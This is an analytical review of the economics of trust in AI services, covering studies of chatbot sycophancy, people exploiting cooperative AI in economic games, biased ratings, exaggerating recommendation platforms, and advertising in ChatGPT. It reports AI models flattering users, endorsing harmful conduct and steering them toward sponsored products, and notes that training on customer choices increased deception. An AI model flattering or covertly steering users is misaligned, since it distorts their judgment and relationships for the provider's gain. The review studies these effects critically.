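Reciprocity works only if users respond to how a service has treated them, and users of an AI service respond mostly with ratings and repeat visits. Both depend on how good the service seems to them, so users may reward a service that harms them while pleasing them.

People reward software they believe has helped them. In *The role of individual recognition in shaping empathy and trust*, participants were more willing to help an artificial agent and keep using it if it had helped them first. The problem is how they respond to an agent that only seems to have helped.

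### Rewards for flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, the models sided with 51% of the writers, all of whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

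Fortune (2026) describes someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree branch in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for having looked for a bin. The people who wrote the top answers said that visitors should take their rubbish home.

The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often overall than people did. This figure seems to be the average of the three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. The figure also depends on the choice of Reddit posts, because picking only posts that the forum had condemned set the human rate for those posts at zero.

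Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

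The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after flattering replies than after critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, reply warm or neutral in tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
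| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, flattery made people about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and about 13% more willing to use the model again. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies from the model apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

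Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that the user ignored the advice.

According to Stanford (2026), participants rated the flattering and critical models as equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and often defended them in neutral, academic language. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know models flatter them but don't realize the flattery is "making them more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

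### What this does to the no-exploitation condition

The condition assumes that exploitation drives some users away. If flattery brings users back instead, the expected loss on the right-hand side becomes a gain, and flattery is profitable even if it earns the provider nothing extra today.

Suppose each user is worth 1 per period, δ is 0.9, and 10% of users leave an honest service each period. Each user is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, in total. If flattery reduces departures to 8%, that rises to about 5.8, so the provider gains about 10% without charging anyone more. These departure rates are invented, since Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, not how long they stayed.

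Patience makes a provider less honest here, though it usually does the opposite. A company that looks further ahead gains more from keeping its users, and therefore from flattering them. With δ at only 0.5, the same drop in departures raises a user's value by less than 2%.

Indirect reciprocity fails in the same way. Users sincerely give the flattering adviser the best reviews, so newcomers who rely on reviews will choose it. The thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy were also sincere.

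Whether such flattery counts as exploitation depends on what fully informed users would think of it. Someone who wanted comfort might be content with it, but someone who wanted to know whether to apologize might object on learning that the chatbot sided with almost everybody. Cheng and colleagues didn't tell participants what flattery does and then ask them to rate the replies again, which would have tested this.

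### Objections to the flattery experiments

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. But without a neutral condition, it is unclear how much flattery raised a model's ratings and how much criticism lowered them. This matters for competition, because a flattering chatbot's most likely rival is a tactful one that mentions the other person's point of view, and people might like that one just as much.

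Nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case a chatbot that took their side gave them good advice. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them, but participants had less at stake.

People also gave their ratings immediately after a single exchange. Someone who loses a friend after following a chatbot's advice might later regret it and stop using the chatbot, or they might blame the friend. Advice about a quarrel is largely a credence good, meaning that users can't judge its quality even after following it, because nobody finds out what an apology would have achieved.

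All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English. Reddit users have their own norms, though the main comparison gave similar results with paid online workers as the human baseline. The 11 models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, which are now old, so the 49% figure doesn't describe current chatbots. People's preference for agreement is less likely to have changed.

Meng (2026), in a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but raises questions about method and interpretation. The reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, concedes that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once, and they expect a different amount of agreement from each. This weakens the claim that models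 agree too much by a particular amount, but it doesn't affect the randomized comparison, in which people preferred the model that took their side.

### When biased ratings make good work unprofitable

Users can also discourage good conduct by giving it bad ratings. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) models a marketplace like Uber or Airbnb, where customers usually deal with a provider only once. The model has 40 providers, half of them from a marginalized group. Each job pays 1.2, and doing it well costs the provider 1. A provider's rating is Good or Bad and reflects only the latest job. Customers rate poor work Bad and good work Good, except that they rate some of the marginalized group's good work Bad.

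In a simplified example, a provider keeps 0.2 from a job done well and 1.2 from a job done badly, so good work pays better only if it brings in more than six times as many jobs. Suppose a Good rating brings in seven times as many jobs as a Bad one. Fairly rated providers then earn more by doing good work. But if customers wrongly give a Bad rating to 30% of a provider's good work, doing good work brings in only 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 = 5.2 times as many jobs. That provider earns more by doing poor work, which then seems to justify the customers' prejudice.

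The simulations produced the same split. In one example, customers chose from a list of ten providers and wrongly marked down 30% of the marginalized group's good work. When the platform reserved five places on the list for providers with Good ratings, the providers who worked well were mostly from the favoured group. When it reserved all ten, both groups worked well. But relying so heavily on ratings also put marginalized providers on the list less often, which lowered their income.

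Smit and Santos found that a platform could narrow the income gap by reserving some of the highly rated places for marginalized providers, with almost no effect on customers. With a list of 20 and customers who paid close attention to ratings, the best number of reserved places was three when the bias was 15% and nine when it was 50%. Reserving places still helped when the platform had only a rough estimate of the bias.

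An honest chatbot is in a similar position to the marginalized providers if users mark it down for unwelcome advice. It may be worse off, because Smit and Santos assume that poor work never earns a Good rating, while flattery often does. Suppose honest advice gets a Good rating 80% of the time and flattery gets one 90% of the time. If a Good rating again brings in seven times as many users, honest advice attracts 5.8 users for every 6.4 that flattery does. Giving ratings more weight encourages good work in the original model, but here it would increase flattery's advantage. Reserving places for honest services would also be harder, since a platform can't easily tell which ones are honest.

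### Whether people return a machine's cooperation

A provider that treats people well also relies on them not to take advantage of it, for example by abusing a generous refund policy. Several experiments have tested whether people are as fair to a cooperative machine as to a cooperative person.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with 1,975 people, using five games. Each participant played one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI that copied how people had played. In their version of the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

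In three other games, both players chose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In Chicken, defecting earns more only if the other player cooperates, and in Stag Hunt, only if the other player defects. The fifth game, Reciprocity, ended with one player choosing whether to split $2 equally or keep it all, after the other had taken a risk that could bring them no gain.

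| Decision | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

People trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person, but were much less likely to repay its trust. They didn't seem to be doing this just to beat the machine. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner outscores the partner but earns fewer points than by cooperating, and cooperation with the AI was not significantly lower than with a person.

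Four of the nine experiments repeated the trust game and Chicken with different descriptions of the AI. Some participants learned that the AI was earning money for an institution, while others learned almost nothing about it. Participants still exploited the AI in the trust game, but the results for Chicken were less clear.

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) made the machine's role as a partner more realistic by having ChatGPT decide on behalf of a real person, who kept the winnings. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games and the rest tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The study used a version of ChatGPT released in January 2023.

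In the trust game, 62% of players trusted their partner when ChatGPT was deciding, compared with 74% when a person was. Cooperation fell from 56% to 49% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 76% to 70% in Stag Hunt. Players who were trusted could return up to 6 units, and they returned an average of 2.35 when ChatGPT had decided to trust them and 2.55 when a person had. Players dividing 10 units offered 4.53 when ChatGPT was deciding and 4.81 when a person was. They also found it harder to coordinate with ChatGPT when both sides had to pick the same word from a list.

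Some of this caution was justified, because ChatGPT often returned little in the trust game, although it always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Participants couldn't have learned this during the experiment, because they saw no results between games.

When players didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Players who could hand over their decisions to ChatGPT did so 41% of the time when their partner wouldn't know and 38% when the partner would. Using an AI openly therefore puts people at a disadvantage, which they seem to have anticipated.

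The willingness to exploit machines also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of second players repaid a person's trust and 56% repaid an AI's, compared with 75% and 34% in the American data. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated equally often with people and with AI.

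The ten-point gap in Japan could be due to chance, but the study had only a 23% probability of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out that Japanese people exploit machines to some extent. The evidence that they exploit machines less than Americans do is stronger, though it comes mainly from the trust game. The researchers collected the Japanese data in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

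### Why people hold back

People might treat machines less generously because a machine can't be hurt, or because they expect nothing from it in return. The second explanation doesn't fit the results for second players in the trust game. The AI had already trusted them, they alone decided the outcome, and there was no later round. In the 2021 experiments, 83% of these players had expected the AI to cooperate, about the same as the 79% who expected it of a person.

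Players' reported emotions support the first explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5, and they felt much the same about exploiting people. The 2025 paper treats this as a correlation, so it isn't clear that guilt restrains people.

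If people exploit machines because nobody gets hurt, they should hold back when a real person bears the loss. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, where a real person bore the loss, the amount that players returned fell by only 8% when ChatGPT was involved. In the American trust game, the share of people who returned anything fell by more than half. This difference fits the explanation, but the experiments also differed in country, stakes and the choices available. People also still exploited an AI that earned money for an institution, which is closer to a company than an individual is.

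Expectations matter more when people have to trust first. Players in the ChatGPT study expected less kindness from it than from people, which could explain why fewer trusted it. Players who moved first in the 2021 experiments showed no such reluctance, perhaps because the researchers had told them that the AI was being developed to reason like a human. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* attributes lower trust in AI partly to people seeing it as cold. If so, a provider could gain trust by making its service sound friendlier without treating users any better.

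Karpus and colleagues suggest another explanation. A person who cooperates gives up a chance to gain at someone else's expense, and others may feel they should make a similar sacrifice in return. But people may think a program that cooperates is only doing what someone designed it to do, so they owe it nothing.

Users who take advantage of a fair service make fairness less profitable, whatever their reason. In the earlier example, a 5.6% chance that a user would leave kept the provider honest. If abuse by users cut the profit from honest service by a quarter and left the provider's gain from exploiting users unchanged, that chance would have to rise to 7.4%.

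### Whether people punish a machine that defects

People who would exploit a generous machine may not punish a selfish one. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, studied both behaviors in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner whom the researchers described as either a bot or a person. In both cases the partner was a simple program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat.

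The participants cooperated more with partners that played tit-for-tat or always cooperated than with partners that chose at random, and less with those that always defected. When a partner always cooperated, they exploited it more if it was a bot than if it was supposedly a person.

But participants were more lenient with bots that always defected. By the seventh round of the first experiment, they were cooperating more with a defecting bot than with a supposed person who defected just as often. The second experiment showed a similar trend. Harrell and Traeger suggest that participants may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or may have accepted behaviour from a bot that they wouldn't accept from a person.

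The ChatGPT study offers weak evidence in the other direction. A player who refuses an unfair offer punishes the proposer, because both then get nothing. Participants demanded at least 4.17 of 10 units when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person did. The difference was statistically significant but tiny.

People in both studies were unable to leave for another partner, which is the punishment that hurts a provider most. People may find it easier to leave a machine than a person if they feel less guilty about it, but the polite goodbyes in the companion-app experiment suggest that this isn't true of everyone.

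### Effects on cooperation between people

After the first ten rounds, Harrell and Traeger paired each participant with a new partner, another real participant, for ten more rounds. Those who had first played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the new partner than those who had played with a supposed person. Their odds of cooperating were 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. If 60% of people would have cooperated after playing with a supposed person, about 42% in the first experiment and 53% in the second would have cooperated after playing with a supposed bot.

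The second experiment gives the more reliable figure. In the first, people who had played with a bot were more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real, which could explain some of the drop. The researchers also paired people who had met the same kind of partner, so two players with the same bad experience could reinforce each other's behaviour. In the second experiment, they paired people at random, and those who had played with a bot were no more suspicious than the others.

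Participants in the second experiment also felt less empathy for a bot than for a supposed person before the game began. This difference statistically accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. But the researchers didn't manipulate empathy separately, so something else may have caused both the lower empathy and the drop in cooperation. For example, people may have found it unsettling to switch from a seemingly predictable bot to a person.

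The way the bot played also affected how people treated the next person. In the second experiment, the odds of cooperating with the new person were at first 93% higher after a tit-for-tat partner than after a random one. This outweighed the effect of having played with a bot, so people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot cooperated more at first than those who had played with a supposed person choosing at random. The benefit faded by about the fifth round. The harm from a partner that always defected took a few rounds to appear and then lasted until the end of the game.

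These partners were simple programs that appeared on screen as a picture of a robot and couldn't talk. A chatbot might evoke more empathy and do less harm. The second game also followed within minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts for days or builds over years of use.

In the flattery experiments, people who had discussed a real quarrel with the flattering AI model were less willing to make up with the other person, who had never used the service and so couldn't give it a bad rating. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might explain the effect.

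The idea that AI is reducing trust across society is still conjecture. Harrell and Traeger cite experiments in which people became less willing to punish an unfair person after dealing with an unfair algorithm. Those experiments didn't include a fair algorithm for comparison, so they can't separate the effect of unfairness from the effect of dealing with a machine. If the same happens with AI services, it could weaken indirect reciprocity by making people less willing to report bad treatment. None of these experiments gave participants a chance to warn the next user.

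## When competition and business models protect users

Competition could protect users even if every provider cares only about money. A provider that exploits its users gives its rivals a chance to win them over by treating them better. Users only have to move to whichever service suits them best, and they don't need to feel wronged or want to punish anybody. But this works only if a better service exists and users can identify it and switch without losing much.

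In the experiment with sponsored books, shoppers who judged a chatbot on their own were poor at telling whether it was steering them toward sponsored titles. Software that records how past recommendations turned out might do better.

### An agent that remembers who exaggerated

In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) modelled a market in which each user has an AI agent that asks several competing platforms for a recommendation and picks one. Each recommended item has a true value to the user between 0 and 1, but platforms can freely exaggerate it. A platform can describe an item worth 0.4 as worth anything from 0.4 to 1. The agent learns the true value only of the item its user consumes.

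Without any records, all the platforms exaggerate as much as they can. Suppose nine out of ten platforms claim that their items are worth 1, and the tenth has an item worth 0.7. The agent favours high claims but chooses partly at random, to a degree set by ν. If ν is 0.5, the agent picks the tenth platform 5.7% of the time if it is honest and 10% of the time if it claims 1 like the others. No platform can gain by claiming less than 1, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to claim 1. The agent then chooses at random among identical claims, and the user gets an average item, however good the best one is.

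The researchers then let the agent keep a correction for each platform, starting at zero. After each purchase, the agent moves the correction towards the difference between the platform's claim and the item's true value, then subtracts the correction from the platform's next claim. A number η sets how far the correction moves. At η = 1, it equals the latest difference, so if a platform claims 1 for an item worth 0.4, its correction becomes 0.6 and its next claim of 1 counts as 0.4. Steady exaggeration therefore soon stops working, but a platform can still mislead the agent by exaggerating a little one time and a lot the next.

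Zheng and colleagues proved that users do at least as well on average as they would have done by staying with their original platform if

T ≥ nΨ / (G − w/(2ν)),

provided that G is greater than w/(2ν). The symbols mean the following:

- T is the number of interactions per user.
- n is the number of platforms.
- G is the average gain over the original platform that users could count on if every description were accurate.
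- w is the most that any platform's exaggeration to the same user varies between occasions.
- Ψ is an upper limit on the total harm that one platform can do to a user through claims the agent hasn't yet learned to correct. It equals the sum of 1 − e^(−(1−η)^k/ν) over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where k counts the user's earlier purchases from that platform. At η = 1, this is just 1 − e^(−1/ν).

A user can therefore lose at most nΨ across all n platforms while the agent is learning, or nΨ/T per interaction. Varying exaggeration can cause a loss of up to w/(2ν) in every interaction, and further purchases don't reduce that limit. The guarantee applies when G is large enough to cover both losses.

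With ten platforms, ν = 0.5, η = 1 and G = 0.2, Ψ is about 0.865. If w is 0.05, the required number of interactions is 8.65/0.15, which rounds up to 58. The table shows how quickly this number grows as exaggeration varies more.

| Variation in exaggeration (w) | Interactions needed for the guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 87 |
| 0.15 | 173 |
| 0.2 or more | No guarantee |

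Someone who picks a song every day would reach 58 interactions in two months, but someone who books two flights a year would need 29 years. With 20 platforms instead of ten, the number of interactions doubles to about 116. Having more users doesn't help, because each agent learns only from its own user's purchases, which is a form of direct reciprocity. Sharing records between agents would be indirect reciprocity and could help them learn faster, as long as platforms exaggerated to everyone in the same way.

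During the slow start, the user can do worse than by staying with the original platform. In one of the paper's examples, the original platform always offers items worth c, one new platform offers items worth 1, and the other new platforms offer items worth nothing. Every platform claims its items are worth 1. If c is 0.5 and there are 20 platforms, the user averages at most 0.15 over the first ten interactions, compared with 0.5 for staying put. The average is low because the agent uses most of those interactions to find out which platforms are worthless, even though a perfect option is available throughout.

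The guarantee also assumes that w is small without explaining why a platform would keep its exaggeration steady. A platform that wanted to deceive the agent would have reason to vary it.

### Tests in simulated markets

Zheng and colleagues simulated 128 users who each made 4,096 choices while platforms adjusted how much they exaggerated to attract users. In an artificial market with 16 platforms, users without records did 0.039 worse, on the scale from 0 to 1, than if they had stayed on their original platform. Users with records did 0.048 better, but about a third of them did worse than if they had stayed, and the average user was still behind after 64 choices.

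The formula is cautious. In a separate test with limits on exaggeration, it required 1,465 interactions, but users were already ahead by 128.

The results were less favourable when the researchers built a market from Amazon data on musical instruments. They divided 2,048 real products among 32 invented platforms and measured an item's value by how closely its description matched the user's interests. With 16 platforms, records reduced the average loss from 0.014 to 0.008. The remaining loss was small enough to be due to chance, though about two thirds of users did worse than on their original platform.

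Users would have come out slightly behind even if every platform had been honest, so exaggeration wasn't the main reason they lost out. The best item on any platform was only 0.039 better on average than the one on the user's original platform, and the agent lost 0.046 through the randomness in its choices. When the researchers made those choices less random, the average result became slightly positive, though still within the range of chance. It also became positive when they estimated value from customers' ratings. A user whose provider is already nearly the best available therefore has little to gain from searching, however good the records are.

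Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, ran a similar market with language models playing the users, their agents and the platforms. A third of the platforms exaggerated, using confident and selectively positive language without inventing facts. When agents had no record of how each platform's earlier claims had turned out, the exaggerating platforms won 73–78% of the top places in the agents' rankings. When agents could see those records, the share fell to 36–41%, close to these platforms' one-third share of the market's platforms, and users more often bought the product that suited them.

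Searching many platforms also raised the chance that this product was among the candidates from about one in five to nearly nine in ten. But adding still more platforms made users less likely to buy it, because the agent's shortlist had room for only a few products.

### When providers' biases cancel out

In those models, platforms differ in what they offer but all want to attract the user. Providers can also disagree about what they want users to do. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) show in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that this disagreement can help users.

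Suppose two drug companies each offer doctors an AI assistant. Each company wants patients to recover but also gains when a doctor prescribes its own drug. If the doctor has to choose one of the two drugs, exactly one company gets the sale, so adding the companies' interests together cancels their biases and leaves only their shared interest in the patient's recovery. Therefore, if both assistants give a doctor bad advice, at least one company would gain by offering good advice, and the doctor would switch to its assistant.

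Competition can protect users even when no single provider is on their side. The general condition is that each user's interests are roughly a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of what the different providers want from that user. Collina and colleagues proved that, if this holds and providers can personalize their models, every user does nearly as well as with a provider that shared their goals completely and knew everything the providers know between them.

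Without personalization, the result can fail. Suppose two providers know a fact that would help both Maria and Tom. One provider earns 1 if Maria uses the fact and 2 if Tom stays ignorant and does nothing, while the other earns 1 if Tom uses it and 2 if Maria does nothing. If each provider has to give everyone the same answers, revealing the fact earns it 1 and keeping quiet earns it 2, so both keep quiet. With personalization, one provider tells Maria and the other tells Tom. Both users get the fact, and each provider earns 1 instead of 2.

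This result differs from the earlier examples, in which a provider used personalization to exploit inattentive users, because Collina and colleagues assume users try the available models and learn which one serves them best. Personalization then forces providers to compete for each user separately, but when users can't compare models this way, it lets providers find the people who won't notice they are being exploited.

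Providers' biases also have to differ. If every chatbot company earns more from longer conversations, adding their interests together makes the bias larger, and a user who wants short answers has no better provider to choose. The researchers tested their condition by treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The groups' opinions were fairly close to a mixture of the models' opinions, and closer with more models. But the test compared opinions on survey questions and didn't examine how the companies make money.

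More choice doesn't always help either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms serve two groups of users and choose which company's model to offer. At first they pick different models, and users' average satisfaction is 0.85. When a third model appears that does fairly well with both groups, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84. The drop is tiny, but the example shows that a new competitor can leave some users without the service that suited them.

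### Why a rival may not expose a trick

If users can't spot exploitation themselves, a competitor could point it out to them. Economists have found that competitors may have no reason to.

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson studied products with extra costs that some buyers overlook, such as hotel rooms with expensive parking. Suppose a room costs the hotel $100 a night and parking costs it nothing, but it charges guests $20 to park. Half the guests are naive and discover the fee when they arrive. The other half know about it and park elsewhere, which takes $5 worth of effort. Competition pushes the room price down to $90, where hotels break even. Naive guests pay $110 in total, and the others pay the equivalent of $95.

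A rival could tell everyone about the parking fee and offer a room with free parking for $100, the lowest price it can afford. But a naive guest would then learn to park elsewhere and could stay at the old hotel for $95 in total, so the rival would not win that guest. In general, a hidden fee survives if the fee multiplied by the share of naive customers exceeds the cost of avoiding it. Here those amounts are $10 and $5. If parking elsewhere took $12 worth of effort, the old hotel would cost informed guests $102 in total, and they would prefer the rival.

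A chatbot that steers people towards sponsored products could work the same way. A user who knows the one-sentence request from *Just Ask for a Table* could keep using a free service and avoid most of the steering, while naive users fund the service for both by buying worse products. An honest rival that charged a fee would gain little by teaching people the request, because they could then stay with the free service.

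In the hotel example, competition at least returns the hidden fee to guests through cheaper rooms. It can't do that when the price is already zero. In *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (2017), Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka studied markets where the visible price can't fall any further, so companies keep the profits from deception and have a reason to protect it.

Suppose five equally popular chatbots are free to use, and each costs $1 a month per user to run and earns $4 a month per user by steering people to worse products, for a profit of $3. Users who understood this would value an honest version at $1.50 a month, so a provider that exposed the steering could charge at most $1.50 and make 50 cents per user. Even if it won every user, it would earn less than before, because a $3 profit on a fifth of the market equals 60 cents for every user in the market.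 All five therefore stay silent. With seven or more providers, each has a small enough share of the market that exposing the steering is more profitable than staying silent. But if users valued the honest version at only 80 cents, nobody could sell it at a profit, and exposure wouldn't be worthwhile with any number of competitors.

Companies sometimes criticize a rival's business model. Anthropic and OpenAI both bought Super Bowl commercials in February 2026, when OpenAI was about to put ads in ChatGPT. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes Anthropic as betting that the ads would change people's behaviour. Anthropic's commercials were received better on social media than OpenAI's, but most people on Forrester's consumer panel said they would tolerate ads in exchange for free access. Anthropic earns its money in other ways, so it had no advertising profits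 to protect by keeping quiet.

### What each business model rewards

A provider's source of income determines which users it can't afford to lose and how it might profit at their expense.

| Source of income | What earns the money | How a provider could earn more at users' expense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Views of ads and clicks on them | Prolong conversations or steer them towards things to buy |
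| Subscriptions | Users renewing | Flatter users or make it hard to leave |
| Commission | Completed purchases | Recommend whatever pays the most |
| Usage fees | The amount of work the model does | Give longer answers or take unnecessary steps |

Subscriptions give a provider the most to lose. Suppose a subscriber brings in $100 of profit a year and a free user brings in $1 from ads. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, losing the subscriber costs the provider $900 in present value, and losing the free user costs $9. If exploiting either user adds $1 a year, honesty earns the provider at least as much when the yearly chance that an exploited user finds out and leaves is at least 0.11% for the subscriber and 11% for the free user. The subscription price works like the premium that Klein and Leffler thought honest sellers need. If a free user costs more to serve than they bring in, the provider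 has no future profit to protect.

But subscriptions reward a provider for keeping users whatever the reason they stay, even if they stay for the flattery or forget to cancel.

Commissions create the most direct conflict. An assistant that earns 5% of the fare makes $10 from a $200 flight and $20 from a $400 flight. A fixed fee per booking would remove the reason to push the expensive flight, just as equal markups make a repair shop indifferent between repairs. But the fee would still reward the assistant for persuading people to take trips they didn't need. The agent that Zheng and colleagues propose could have the same problem. It works only for its user, but if platforms paid its provider for each purchase, the provider would have a reason to ignore the agent's records.

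Many companies combine several sources of revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising alongside consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and usage fees. Most ChatGPT users don't pay. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the service had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and a reported 35 million of them, about 4%, subscribed to the Plus or Pro plans.

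### Advertising in chatbots

ChatGPT is the largest chatbot that carries ads. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on February 9, 2026. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted 83 countries and reported 20,000 advertisers in late August.

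Microsoft began showing ads in its Bing chatbot in 2023. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot can therefore serve advertisers without displaying ads itself. Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations.

Besides labelling ads and keeping them away from sensitive topics, OpenAI set the following rules when the test began:

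- Logged-in adults see ads on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have none.
- Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.
- Ads don't appear in accounts whose users say they are under 18 or seem to be.
- Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but no conversations or personal details.

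EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from ChatGPT's answers. A separate system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model also uses the chat to select candidate ads. If the ad system fails, the user still gets an answer without delay.

Separating the two systems stops an advertiser from changing a particular answer, but it doesn't determine how the company trains the model. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* raises the question of how users could trust a model if its developer trained it to bring in advertising revenue. El and Zou's experiments suggest this worry is reasonable, since training on customers' choices often increased deception. According to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*, one of OpenAI's advertising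 principles rules out optimizing for engagement. Users can't easily check whether OpenAI follows this principle, because they don't see how it chooses between model versions.

The pressure on these rules is likely to grow. At the end of August 2026, ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, or less than $1 per weekly user. *OpenAI Plans on Marketing Its Way To Glory. Bonne Chance!* (Battelle, 2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would be about $83 per user at today's numbers. Some of the increase could come from gaining users and showing ads to more existing ones, but OpenAI is also making its ads more valuable to advertisers. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a more visual format and better tools for measuring ads' results. In November, *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT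 Ad Buying Channels* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that advertisers could set their bids and budgets through two outside companies, though OpenAI still decides which ads appear and where.

### Whether users leave after a breach of trust

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. The company didn't explain how it measures trust. Labelled ads aren't a breach of trust, so the result can't show what users would do if they discovered that ChatGPT had secretly steered them. Forrester's panel answered questions about what they would accept, which may not match what they do.

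Facebook is a better-known precedent. In March 2018, news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In a survey that spring, the Pew Research Center found that 26% of American adults who used Facebook had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 42% had taken a break of several weeks or more. Yet Facebook reported that its daily users in the United States and Canada rose from 184 million at the end of 2017 to 186 million at the end of 2018. Many people who deleted the app probably came back or used the website instead. A chatbot company might lose more users in a similar scandal, because they don't rely on it to keep in touch with friends.

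### Memory and the cost of moving

Many chatbots gradually build up a record of a user's job, health, family and preferred style of answer from past conversations. A user who moves to another service also loses this record and has to explain everything again.

The cost of moving sets a limit on how badly a provider can treat a user who is fully aware of what is happening. Suppose moving costs the user s, exploitation costs them L per month compared with the best alternative, and they give next month a weight of d relative to this month. Staying costs L/(1 − d) in total, so they leave only if

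L > s(1 − d).

If moving takes five hours that the user values at $20 each, s is $100. With d at 0.99, the provider can take up to $1 a month from the user without losing them. That is $12 a year, more than ten times what OpenAI's ads currently bring in per user. If moving cost only $10, the limit would be 10 cents a month.

A chatbot's memory can also make exploiting users more profitable. The details that make a chatbot useful to someone who is anxious or in debt also reveal how to sell them things. OpenAI uses past chats and memories to choose ads, although users can turn this off. The longer someone uses such a service, the more its provider can learn about their weaknesses and the more they lose by leaving.

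Data portability, the ability to take one's data elsewhere, makes it easier to switch providers. ChatGPT has let users download their conversations since 2023, and a new assistant could read the file and recover much of the information the old one had. European data protection law also gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format. That right doesn't clearly extend to what a company has inferred from the data, which may be the most useful part of a chatbot's memory.

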